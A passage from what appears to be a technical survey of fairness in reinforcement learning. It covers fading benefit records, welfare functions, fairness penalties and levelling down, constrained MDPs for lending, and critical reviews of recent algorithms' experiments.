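FairQCM also trained on larger batches in the doughnut simulation. Each update used 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the agent that stored the same counts and 256 for the recurrent network, so some of FairQCM's advantage may come from extra computation. FairQCM also won a smaller test with three customers and 12 steps, which used tables instead of neural networks, so batch size played no part. The evidence that replaying experiences speeds up learning is therefore reasonably good for problems of this size. But a bank has thousands of applicants, and tests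 with at most four people can't show whether the method would still work when the invented experiences cover only a tiny fraction of the possible records.

In the lending example, equal numbers of loans mean equal approval rates only because the groups are the same size and apply equally often. The record also holds only the difference between group totals, so one person in each group could receive all of that group's loans without affecting the score. Cimpean and colleagues developed a framework that represents both individuals and groups in the decision process. In their experiments with it, they found that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals do not necessarily imply each other.

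A record of group totals also has a legal drawback. If group A is two loans behind, the agent will tend to choose an applicant from A over an equally good one from B because of the group. This could count as direct discrimination, as with the counterfactual states in the opioid study. The doughnut record avoids this problem because it counts what each person has received.

### Letting old decisions fade

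The simulations stop after 40 or 100 steps, but a deployed system may run for years. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a record that fades:

new record = γₚ × old record + latest benefit,

where γₚ is between 0 and 1. At γₚ = 1 the agent remembers everything, and at γₚ = 0 it remembers only the latest step. If no single benefit exceeds 1, the record can never exceed 1/(1 − γₚ), or 100 when γₚ is 0.99. Rounded to whole numbers, it then needs about 100 levels per person however long the system runs, while a complete record needs about 10,000 levels after 10,000 steps. Fading does not solve the problem of many people, because ten people with 100 levels each still have 10²⁰ possible joint records.

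Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with ten recipients and two resources per step. Two of the recipients usually benefited more from a resource than the others, so an allocator concerned only with total benefit would keep favouring them. With a complete record, the agent learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent without a record. Agents with fading records learned fair policies even at 10,000 steps, and γₚ = 0.99 worked well for both welfare functions in the study. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the complete record's failure to the growing number of possible records. However, the agent also received raw totals that kept getting larger, and neural networks often learn poorly from such inputs, so this might be a simpler explanation. If so, rescaling the totals might help even with a complete record.

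There is also a moral argument for forgetting. If one person is alone for ten steps and receives everything before a second person joins, an agent that has a complete record and tries to equalise totals will give everything to the newcomer until they are level, although the first person took nothing from anyone. But a fading record discounts real discrimination too. At γₚ = 0.99, a past disadvantage counts for half as much after 69 steps and for less than 1% after 500, even if nobody has made up for it. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research showing that people discount distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. That describes how people judge fairness, but a group that a lender refused for years could reasonably claim that it is still owed the loans.

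## Putting fairness into the reward with welfare functions and penalties

A welfare function combines the outcomes of several people or groups into one number. The sum of logarithms that rewarded the agent in the doughnut simulation is one example. The choice of function determines how much total benefit the agent may give up to help those who have less. The main alternative is to keep the original reward and subtract a penalty for the gap between groups.

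### Four welfare functions

Utilitarian welfare is the average of everyone's outcomes. The worst-off rule, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the lowest outcome. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the outcomes, which gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. Generalised Gini welfare sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average, with weights that decrease along the list. The table applies each function to two people whose outcomes are either (9, 4) or (5, 5).

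| Welfare function | Formula for two people | (9, 4) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (v₁ + v₂) / 2 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Worst-off | min(v₁, v₂) | 4 | 5 |
| Nash | √(v₁ × v₂) | 6 | 5 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 × lower + 1/3 × higher | 5.67 | 5 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × lower + 0.1 × higher | 4.5 | 5 |

The equal outcome scores highest under the worst-off rule, and under generalised Gini when the weight on the lower outcome exceeds 0.8. Generalised Gini is the same as utilitarian welfare when the weights are equal, and the same as the worst-off rule when all the weight is on the lowest outcome.

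*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a fair welfare function should have. It should rise when someone gains and nobody loses, and it should not depend on who gets which outcome. It should also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises welfare, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. Utilitarian welfare fails this last test, since (8, 5) and (9, 4) have the same average. The worst-off rule fails the first, since it scores (9, 5) and (5, 5) equally even though one person is better off by 4 and the other is no worse off. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) uses generalised Gini with strictly positive weights partly to avoid this problem.

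Nash welfare's ranking stays the same if one person's outcomes are all multiplied by 10, so a designer need not put everyone's outcomes on a common scale. However, it requires nonnegative outcomes, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

None of these functions uses a protected attribute. A designer concerned about discrimination can apply them to each group's average outcome instead of each person's outcome. But the score then leaves out inequality within groups, as it did in the lending simulation, and a group of ten people counts as much as a group of a thousand.

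### Averaging before or after

Returns depend partly on chance, so the designer has to decide whether to average them before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people gets an indivisible good worth 1, and the welfare function is the minimum of their outcomes. Averaging first gives 0.5, because that is each person's expected outcome. Averaging afterwards gives 0, because one person gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

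Fan and colleagues use expected welfare, which applies the welfare function to each episode before averaging, because otherwise a policy could count as fair even though every episode is unfair. They compare a coin flip that gives everything to one of two people with a policy that gives both slightly less than half for certain. If the certain amount is 0.4 each, that policy has a welfare of 0.4 whether the designer averages first or last. The coin flip has a welfare of 0 if the designer averages last, but 0.5 if the designer averages first, as Siddique, Weng and Zimmer do.

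The expected minimum cannot separate a fair lottery from favouritism, because it is 0 both when a coin toss decides who gets the good and when the agent always gives it to the same person. The minimum of the expected outcomes separates these two cases, but it cannot separate a lottery from taking turns. With two goods, everyone has an expected outcome of 1 whether the agent tosses a coin for each good or gives each person one, although the tosses leave somebody with nothing half the time. The expected minimum is 0.5 for the tosses and 1 for taking turns, so it does separate them.

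### Why an ordinary reward cannot express most welfare functions

An agent with an ordinary reward gets a number after each step and maximises the expected sum, or return. Suppose one policy always gives a good to person A and has return x, while another always gives it to person B and has return y. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them has return (x + y)/2, which can't be higher than both x and y. But the minimum of the two people's expected outcomes is 0.5 under the coin policy and 0 under each of the others, so no choice of x and y ranks the three policies as this minimum does.

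Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that if an ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several returns, that rule must amount to a weighted sum with fixed weights. An ordinary reward therefore cannot reproduce the worst-off rule's ranking unless the same person has the lowest return under every policy, in which case that person's reward is enough. They compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from a few conditions on how a group ranks risky outcomes. Their proof concerns the ranking of all policies. Some reward will make any particular deterministic policy rank highest, but the designer would have to know that policy already.

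Fan and colleagues illustrate a practical problem with fixed weights using a hypothetical delivery company whose agent neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries there, the agent starts to neglect other locations. In the coin example, a tiny change in the weights can make the good always go to B instead of always to A.

Over several steps, expected welfare also depends on what people have already received. For example, the welfare gained by giving someone the last doughnut depends on who has already had one. A reward based only on the visible state cannot account for this history.

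### What algorithms do instead

For expected welfare, the usual solution is again to keep a memory, here of each person's total so far, and to reward the increase in welfare at each step. Suppose the totals are (9, 4) and the Gini weights are 2/3 for the lower total and 1/3 for the higher. Giving one more unit to the second person then raises welfare by 0.67, while giving it to the first raises welfare by 0.33. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare.

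Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning also keeps these totals. It estimates each person's future return from every action, combines these estimates with the totals, and picks the action with the highest resulting welfare. In two simulated environments it achieved higher Nash welfare than any fixed set of weights. But Fan and colleagues also prove that finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even when nothing is random. If it were tractable, an agent handing out indivisible items one by one could efficiently solve an allocation problem already known to be hard.

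The welfare of expected returns is easier to optimise. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that the agent needs no memory for it, because some policy that uses only the current state is optimal, provided it may choose actions at random. Let d(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which a policy takes action a in state s. Person i's expected return is then

Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a),

which is linear in d. The possible values of d form a convex set, so maximising a concave welfare function over them is a convex problem, in which every local optimum is also a global one. *FairDICE* (2025) uses this formulation to learn from recorded data. With logarithms as the welfare function, it resembles the Eisenberg–Gale programme, a classical way of computing fair market equilibria.

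When the environment is too large for that calculation, the agent can follow the gradient of the welfare function. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes earlier work in which this gradient acts as a reward that changes with the policy. For a sum of logarithms, the weight on person i's reward is 1/Jᵢ, where Jᵢ is that person's expected return. If the expected returns are 8 and 2, the weights are 0.125 and 0.5, so a unit of reward for the second person counts four times as much as one for the first. Unlike fixed weights, these move closer together as the second person catches up.

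However, the expected returns have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates bias the weights even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose the true return is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average weight is then (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67 instead of 1/2 = 0.5. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this bias and proves that, with the correction, the amount of data needed grows at the best possible rate as the target error shrinks.

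In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study a platform that shares resources among many participants, such as taxi drivers. They prove that the problem simplifies if the participants are interchangeable. The agent can then maximise the platform's return plus the average participant's return, as long as its policy treats all participants alike. Every participant then has the same expected return, but individual drivers may still end up with very different earnings.

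### Penalties and levelling down

Suppose one policy earns a profit of 100 with a gap of 10 between groups, and another earns 90 with a gap of 2. With a penalty of λ times the gap, their scores are 100 − 10λ and 90 − 2λ, so the second policy scores higher when λ exceeds 10/8 = 1.25, the profit lost per unit of gap closed. An ordinary per-step reward generally cannot express this objective either, because the gap is the absolute difference between two expected returns.

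A penalty can also favour a policy that is worse for everybody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the reward is two people's total outcome minus λ times the gap between them. Then (9, 7) scores 16 − 2λ and (5, 5) scores 10, so (5, 5) scores higher once λ exceeds 3. The worst-off rule avoids this because it ranks outcomes by the lowest one, which is 7 in (9, 7) and 5 in (5, 5). So does any welfare function that meets Tu and colleagues' monotonicity condition, which requires that improving participants' outcomes never reduces welfare. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the gap carries the same risk, since a limit of 1 permits (5, 5) and forbids (9, 7).

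With two people, simple algebra shows when a penalty becomes dangerous:

total − λ × gap = (1 + λ) × lower outcome + (1 − λ) × higher outcome.

When λ is between 0 and 1, this is twice the generalised Gini welfare. When λ is above 1, the better-off person's outcome counts negatively, so the agent gains by reducing it. At λ = 2, for example, (8, 7) scores 13 and (9, 7) scores 12.

The safe range exists only because the reward adds up the same outcomes that the gap compares. But a lender's profit does not include what a loan is worth to the borrower, so even a small λ could lead the lender to refuse creditworthy applicants from the better-off group if each brings in little profit.

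### A penalised policy gradient

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a fairness penalty to it and call the result Fair-PPO. For demographic parity, which they define as equal average returns, the algorithm subtracts λ times

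α × |G₁ − G₀| + β × |V₁ − V₀|.

G is a group's average total reward in the last episode, and V is the average future reward the algorithm predicts for it. Suppose G is 12 for one group and 8 for the other, and V is 5 and 4. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the penalty is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, before multiplying by λ.

The formula leaves unclear how the gap between the groups' rewards affects which actions are chosen. Rewards from a finished episode are fixed numbers, so subtracting the gap from the objective does not by itself make any action more or less likely. The gap has to enter the rewards or the estimates of how good each action was. Another weakness is that training can shrink the term for future rewards by making the two predictions more alike, without changing what either group receives.

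La Malfa and colleagues tested 25 combinations of α and β, including zero for both, which is plain PPO. They also compared Fair-PPO with two earlier methods, FEN and SOTO. FEN switches between an efficient policy and several fairer ones, and SOTO balances each agent's own reward against a welfare function.

One test was a game in which agents grow and eat berries, and half of the agents can move only every second turn. Compared with PPO, Fair-PPO reduced the gap between slow and fast agents but earned lower rewards, and it did about as well as SOTO. Agents following its fairest policies spent more time ripening berries, which helps other agents. FEN had the smallest gap, but this looks like levelling down, because its agents ate berries until they had exhausted the supply and average rewards were far lower than with the other methods.

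The other test simulated a hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom have impaired mobility and need an escort. Three agents assign escorts, send patients to wards and move doctors between wards. The table gives averages over 500 simulated days.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards | Sent to the best ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 | 6.0% |
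| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 19.7% |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 27.6% |

The fairest setting cut the gap by 22% but also cut the number of patients treated by 35%. One setting had a slightly larger gap than plain PPO. The gap alone doesn't show whether impaired patients did better or the others did worse, and it may shrink just because the hospital treats fewer people.

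It is also doubtful that the penalty caused the drop in patients treated. In a separate comparison that split patients by medical priority, plain PPO, again without a penalty, treated only 63.85 patients a day. FEN and SOTO treated nearly the same numbers in both comparisons, so differences between PPO training runs could account for much of the drop. PPO was also a weak starting point, since SOTO treated more than twice as many patients.

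### Learning a set of fair policies

An agent trained with one set of weights learns only one trade-off. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input along with the state, so users can choose the weights after training. They aim to learn a set of Pareto-optimal policies, each of which cannot be improved for one person without making someone else worse off.

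The simplest of their three algorithms replaces the weighted sum in an existing method, Envelope, with generalised Gini welfare. Another version adds past rewards to the state. Suppose two people have received (10, 0) so far, the Gini weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). If the agent counts only future rewards, the options score 2 and 5, so it picks the equal split. If it also counts past rewards, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so it gives all 10 to the person who has received nothing. The last version also chooses actions at random, with probabilities based on each action's estimated value.

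The researchers ran these algorithms in three simulations. In the first, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. In the second, it collects gold, gems and stones on a grid, and in the third it advertises seven products. The baselines were Envelope and two other methods that learn sets of policies, PCN and GPI-LS. Each cell of the table gives the hypervolume, which is larger when the policies cover more of the good trade-offs, followed by the average number of policies found.

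| Method | Species (volume in 10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 / 19.7 | 11.69 / 6.0 | 10.17 / 43.5 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 / 12.0 | 7.33 / 43.0 | 10.44 / 41.0 |
| Envelope | 2.35 / 5.6 | 17.51 / 19.8 | 10.55 / 51.5 |
| Gini welfare | 2.22 / 6.6 | 16.92 / 31.3 | 10.45 / 48.0 |
| Gini welfare, past rewards | 2.34 / 11.7 | 20.38 / 33.5 | 10.51 / 52.2 |
| Gini welfare, past rewards, random actions | 2.91 / 15.4 | 24.40 / 36.1 | 10.62 / 51.1 |

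The full version clearly covered more trade-offs than the baselines in the resource simulation. In the advertising simulation, the differences between methods were much smaller than the variation between runs. The new algorithms also had the highest Gini welfare in all three simulations, but this is a weak test because the baselines did not train on Gini welfare. A comparison with agents trained for a single set of Gini weights would have shown how much welfare, if any, one network loses by covering every set of weights.

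The stated objective is the welfare of expected returns. The 2020 result implies that the best randomised policy for this objective needs no memory, so it would have been useful to test a randomised policy that does not use past rewards.

Their theory also relies on policies that are best for some weighted sum. In the coin example, always choosing A gives (1, 0) and always choosing B gives (0, 1), and no weighted sum ranks a guaranteed (0.4, 0.4) above both. Siddique, Li and Cao acknowledge that such searches can miss parts of the Pareto front. Someone who cares about what people actually receive, and not only about their chances, might prefer one of the missed policies.

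### Steering a trained policy

Retraining an agent is expensive, and the people who use it may settle on a fairness goal only after deployment. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy as it is and add a second network, QFair, which scores each action by its expected effect on welfare. This welfare critic sees the state and everyone's rewards so far. It learns from episodes in which the original policy acts with a small share of random actions. In each state, the combined system then uses

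new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λ × welfare score).

Here λ sets how strongly the critic steers the policy, and at λ = 0 the policy is unchanged. Suppose the original policy picks action a with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.2, and their welfare scores are −1 and +1. At λ = 1, the probability of b rises to 0.65. The critic can never introduce an action that has zero probability under the original policy. The method also rescales the scores in every state to the same spread, so a trivial difference in welfare can shift the probabilities as much as a large one.

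The experiments ran in the same two-species simulation, in a maze of four rooms with three resources, and on a farm with four crops. The researchers added the critic to three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, and compared each with its original version and with a version trained on Gini welfare from the start. In the two-species simulation, the steered policies protected the smaller population best and kept the total competitive. The table gives the results for PPO in the other two simulations.

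| Version of PPO | Farm: total | Farm: worst-off crop | Rooms: total | Rooms: worst-off resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| Steered by the critic | 804 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.22 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 | 280 | 57.05 |

Steering barely helped the worst-off crop, so there was almost no improvement by the worst-off rule, and about 90% of the steered agent's reward still came from a single crop. The researchers call such solutions both fair and efficient because the total reward rose and a measure of inequality fell from 1.00 to 0.88. The original PPO agent was trained to maximise the total, so the rise from 700 to 804 suggests that it had not learned its task well. Training on Gini welfare was also unreliable, since the A2C and DQN versions left the worst-off crop at 0.00 and 0.05.

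The theory behind the critic also mixes up the two orders of averaging. The paper's stated goal is the welfare of expected returns, and it argues that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. But its main theorem is about expected welfare, which is also what the critic learns to predict. The experiments, however, calculate welfare scores from average returns. The two measures differ by 0.5 in the coin example, so a critic trained for one may not do well on the other.

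### Who sets the weight

Every method here contains numbers that set how much fairness counts against other goals, and the researchers chose those numbers for their experiments. La Malfa and colleagues write that anyone deploying such a model has to be open about the trade-off. A weight is a poor way to explain the trade-off to the people affected, because its size depends on the units of measurement. If a designer measures a gap in percentage points instead of fractions, the same policy requires a weight 100 times smaller.

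Siddique, Li and Cao respond to this problem by letting users choose from a set of policies, as Cimpean and colleagues do in *FAReL*. A regulator can compare a profit of 100 and a gap of 10 with a profit of 90 and a gap of 2 without knowing that the two score equally at a penalty weight of 1.25. The regulator can also see whether accepting a slightly lower profit would make the gap much smaller, which is hard to guess in advance.

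Somebody still has to choose a policy, though. The lender would probably pick the first and the disadvantaged group the second. Settling their disagreement requires a rule that combines the interests of several parties, which is what welfare functions were meant to provide. There can also be many policies to choose from. The full algorithm found about 36 for a small grid with three resources, and Siddique, Weng and Zimmer note that the number of Pareto-optimal policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

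The choice also depends on which figures the menu shows. If it lists each person's outcome, (5, 5) is excluded because (9, 7) is better for both people. If it lists only the total and the gap, both options stay, because (9, 7) has the larger total (16 versus 10) and (5, 5) has the smaller gap (0 versus 2). Stakeholders who wanted the smallest gap could then pick (5, 5) without learning that it leaves both people worse off.

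## Imposing fairness as a constraint on the policy

With a constraint, the designer sets the largest acceptable gap, for example 20 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, instead of choosing a penalty weight. The algorithm then has to find the best policy that keeps the gap within that limit.

### Writing the limit as a linear constraint

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one return while keeping others within limits. A delivery robot might maximise its deliveries while keeping its expected energy use below a fixed amount. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this model to groups. They write J_z for the expected return of people in group z and require, for every pair of groups i and j,

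|Jᵢ − Jⱼ| ≤ ε.

The return in this constraint can differ from the one the agent maximises. In the lending example, the bank maximises profit, but applicants want credit, so an applicant's reward is 1 for each loan. The constraint limits the gap between groups in the average number of loans per person.

To find the best policy under such a limit, an analyst can work with the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The frequencies d(s, a) in the welfare calculations were a discounted version of it. For a process with a fixed number of steps, let d_h(s, a) be the probability that a member of a given group is in state s and receives action a at step h. At the first step, these probabilities must match the group's starting distribution. At every later step, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

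Σ_a d_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) d_{h−1}(s′, a′).

Any non-negative numbers d_h(s, a) that meet these conditions correspond to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability d_h(s, a) divided by the sum of d_h over all actions in s.

A group's return is again linear in d, so a limit on the gap between two groups' returns becomes two linear inequalities, one for each direction. The approval rate at step h is also linear, because it is the sum of d_h(s, approve) over all states. If the transition probabilities are known, the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

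Satija and colleagues stress that an ordinary constrained MDP limits one return at a time, while a fairness constraint compares the returns of groups that may respond differently to the same decisions. This difference is small for planning because, if the state includes the group and nobody changes group, the gap between two groups' returns equals the return of an artificial reward. That reward is positive for one group and negative for the other, and each part is divided by that group's share of the population.

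### The price of a stricter limit

Suppose two groups of equal size yield profits of 3 and 1 per approval, and the lender can approve half of all applicants.

| Largest permitted gap in approval rates | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

If the permitted gap is ω, the lender's maximum profit per applicant is 1 + 0.5ω. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to exact parity therefore costs the lender 0.1 per applicant. The slope of 0.5 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the profit lost per unit of tightening.

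An algorithm that does not know the multiplier can learn it during training. It maximises profit − λ(gap − ω) and after each round updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(gap − ω)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the gap is too large and falls while there is room to spare.

With ω = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the example shows a weakness of this method. While λ is below 0.5, the best policy approves only group 1, so the gap is 1 and λ rises by 0.08 a round. After seven rounds λ is 0.56. The best policy then has no gap, and λ falls by 0.02 a round until it drops below 0.5 again. The average gap settles at 0.2, as required, but in about one round in five the lender approves nobody from group 2. A neural network changes its policy more gradually, which can soften the swings. Satija and colleagues note, however, that the size of the worst violation is still an open question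 for such methods. They also test a projection method, which calculates an improved policy within the limit and then fits the network to it. This method has approximate bounds on the worst violation.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) measures the cost of a constraint as the share of the best profit that the decision maker gives up. In the example, exact parity costs 1 − 1.0/1.5, or 33%. The paper's own constraint limits the gap between the groups' average credit scores after the loans have affected them. It proves that with a single round of lending, the worst-case cost approaches 100% as the allowed gap shrinks to zero, even if the two groups start with nearly identical score distributions.

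They find that simple investment policies can keep the cost low over many rounds. Suppose a loan breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8 but raises the borrower's expected score at any probability above 0.5. Loans to people with probabilities between these two values lose money now but improve later applications. A one-round calculation, like the 33% above, can therefore overstate what fairness costs a lender that operates for years.

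### Never favouring an action with lower long-run value

The 2017 definition by Jabbari and colleagues constrains each choice instead of an average over a group. For every state s and every pair of actions,

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s).

The algorithm must satisfy this constraint with high probability at every step of learning. Jabbari and colleagues argue that allowing unfair decisions during training could badly mistreat the people who apply during that time, especially if learning never ends.

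An agent that does not yet know which of two actions is better cannot favour either, so it has to choose between them at random. Many efficient learning algorithms instead deliberately try actions that might turn out well.

Jabbari and colleagues use a corridor of states to show how much the constraint can slow learning. Going right takes the agent one state further, and going left sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except possibly the last, whose reward the agent can discover only by getting there. If the last state also gives 0.5, both directions are equally good everywhere, so until the agent can rule this out, it must choose left or right with equal probability at each step. In a corridor of 21 states, it needs to go right 20 times in a row to reach the end, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. An agent without the constraint could get there in 20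 steps. In general, with k actions and n states, the time to approach the best policy grows like kⁿ. The corridor could represent any benefit that appears only after a long run of good decisions, such as a firm's gain from years of recruiting in an unfamiliar pool of applicants.

After learning, the constraint need not reduce utility, because some optimal policy always satisfies it. Jabbari and Wang's description of the 2017 fairness notion as incompatible with maximising utility is true of learning quickly but not of the final policy.

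Jabbari and colleagues try two relaxations. The first allows the agent to choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one. If the probabilities may differ by 0.1, the agent can go right 55% of the time, but crossing the same corridor still takes about 350,000 steps, and the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of states. The second relaxation, approximate-action fairness, forbids favouring one action over another only if its long-run value is lower by more than α. Far from the end of the corridor, discounting reduces the value of the unknown reward to less than α, so the agent can always go right. Near the end, the reward could still make either direction better by more than α, so the agent must again choose left and right with equal probability.

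Their algorithm for the second relaxation, Fair-E³, takes random actions in an unfamiliar state until it can estimate every action's value there. In familiar states, it discards the actions that are clearly worse than the best and plans with the rest, either to earn reward or to reach unfamiliar states. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of states but includes the factor k^(1/(1 − γ)), where k is the number of actions, and they prove that some exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. With two actions, the factor is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for an agent that gives much weight to the distant future.

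The definition also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call conditional discrimination. A firm may hire from group A whenever A has the better candidate and toss a coin between the two candidates whenever B does. The firm never favours the worse candidate, but A gets more of the jobs.

Another objection is that the definition measures merit by the agent's own reward. Cimpean and colleagues point out that when the reward belongs to the company, a decision can count as fair without being fair to the people it affects. Suppose a company's reward includes a bonus of 0.1 for hiring a man. Hiring a man then has a higher action value than hiring an equally qualified woman, so under the definition the agent may favour him but not her.

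### Limits on the whole episode

Limiting the gap between groups' average returns avoids the corridor problem, since the agent may favour an action it knows little about as long as the gap stays small. Satija and colleagues still want every policy used during learning to respect the limit. Their algorithm starts from a policy that the designer already knows to be fair by some margin, and uses it until the data support a better one.

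The algorithm judges each new policy by the largest gap consistent with the data. Suppose it estimates that a policy would give members of one group 5.0 loans each per episode, with a possible error of 0.4, and members of the other group 4.6, with a possible error of 0.5. The estimated gap is 0.4, but the true gap could be as large as 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3. If the limit is 1, the agent cannot use the policy yet. Once both errors have shrunk to 0.1, the largest possible gap is 5.1 − 4.5 = 0.6, and the agent can use the policy.

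Satija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this algorithm stays within the limit in every episode. Its total shortfall from the best fair policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. In a lending simulation, the algorithm almost never broke the limit, whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact earned more while learning but broke the limit many times.

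The suggested starting policy is to grant every loan, which gives both groups the same value on the fairness measure. This would be expensive for a bank. It could also harm applicants, because a default lowers the borrower's credit score in the simulation. The fairness measure doesn't capture this harm, since it counts every loan as a benefit.

For larger problems, Satija and colleagues added the multiplier and projection methods to PPO and tested both on simulated robots, with differently built robots as the groups. When the starting policy was fair, both methods stayed within a moderately strict limit throughout training, while plain PPO did not. In a maze with a shortcut too narrow for large robots, the random starting policy already favoured the small ones. The fair methods closed the gap partly by delaying the small robots' progress until the large ones had learned the route. This is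 another case of levelling down, and Satija and colleagues warn against using their algorithms where levelling down would be unacceptable. They suggest changing the environment instead, which in the maze would mean widening the shortcut.

### Limits at every step

A limit on the whole episode lets an agent serve one group early and the other late, as in the vaccine example. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead requires demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. Such rules can harm the group they are meant to protect if a lender looks only one step ahead, so the lender in the paper maximises profit over the whole episode.

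In their model, an applicant's state consists of visible features x and a hidden qualification y, both of which can change after each decision. The hidden part makes the problem harder to solve. The policy must treat qualified and unqualified people with the same features alike, which in terms of the occupancy measure means

d_h(x, 1, a) × d_h(x, 0) = d_h(x, 0, a) × d_h(x, 1),

where 1 and 0 are the values of y, and d_h(x, y) is the sum over actions. The equation multiplies unknowns by each other, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Deng and colleagues obtain programs with quadratic constraints, which are NP-hard in general, and solve them approximately with commercial software.

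Equal opportunity raises a similar difficulty even without hidden information, because earlier decisions affect the share of people who are qualified at later steps. Satija and colleagues keep the constraint linear by treating qualified and unqualified people as fixed subgroups, so a borrower who becomes creditworthy halfway through an episode still counts as unqualified.

For demographic parity, equal approval rates at every step guarantee equal average numbers of approvals over the episode. The same reasoning fails for equal opportunity. Suppose the lender approves 90% of qualified applicants in the first year and 50% in the second, in both groups. In group 1, 80% of people are qualified in the first year and 40% in the second, while in group 2 the order is reversed. Over the two years, the lender approves

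group 1: 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 77%

group 2: 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 63%

of qualified applications. Deng and colleagues suggest that their method could also handle this overall rate, but they leave that to future work.

They prove that after k episodes, both the loss of reward and the average violation shrink roughly in proportion to k^(−1/3). Reducing either to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many episodes. Unlike Satija and colleagues' algorithm, this one needs no fair starting policy, but it can break the limit while it learns.

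The proof requires strong assumptions. Any state must be reachable from any other in one step, and the best fair policy must give every applicant some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. The training data must also include whether refused applicants were qualified, which lenders normally cannot observe.

The experiment simulated eight rounds of lending, starting from the credit scores of Black and non-Hispanic white Americans. At a given level of reward, the method violated the fairness constraint less than a version with a squared penalty, and its results varied less between runs. The researchers deliberately chose different rewards for the two groups. In one group, a repaid loan earned 0.1 times the borrower's score and a default lost 0.9 times the score, and in the other group these numbers were swapped. A lender that considers only the current round would therefore demand a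 repayment probability of 90% from one group and 10% from the other. The experiment shows that the constraint can limit the effect of a heavily biased reward, but it provides little evidence of how much reward a lender with an ordinary reward function would lose by being fair.

### Individuals and groups in FAReL

Cimpean and colleagues' framework, FAReL, postpones the choice of an acceptable gap until after training. It extends the MDP with the set of individuals the agent has met and the groups they belong to. Groups can overlap, and membership can change, for instance when a customer makes a payment while travelling on another continent. Each fairness measure is 0 for perfect fairness and negative otherwise. For example, an agent that hires 30% of women and 35% of men scores −0.05 for demographic parity.

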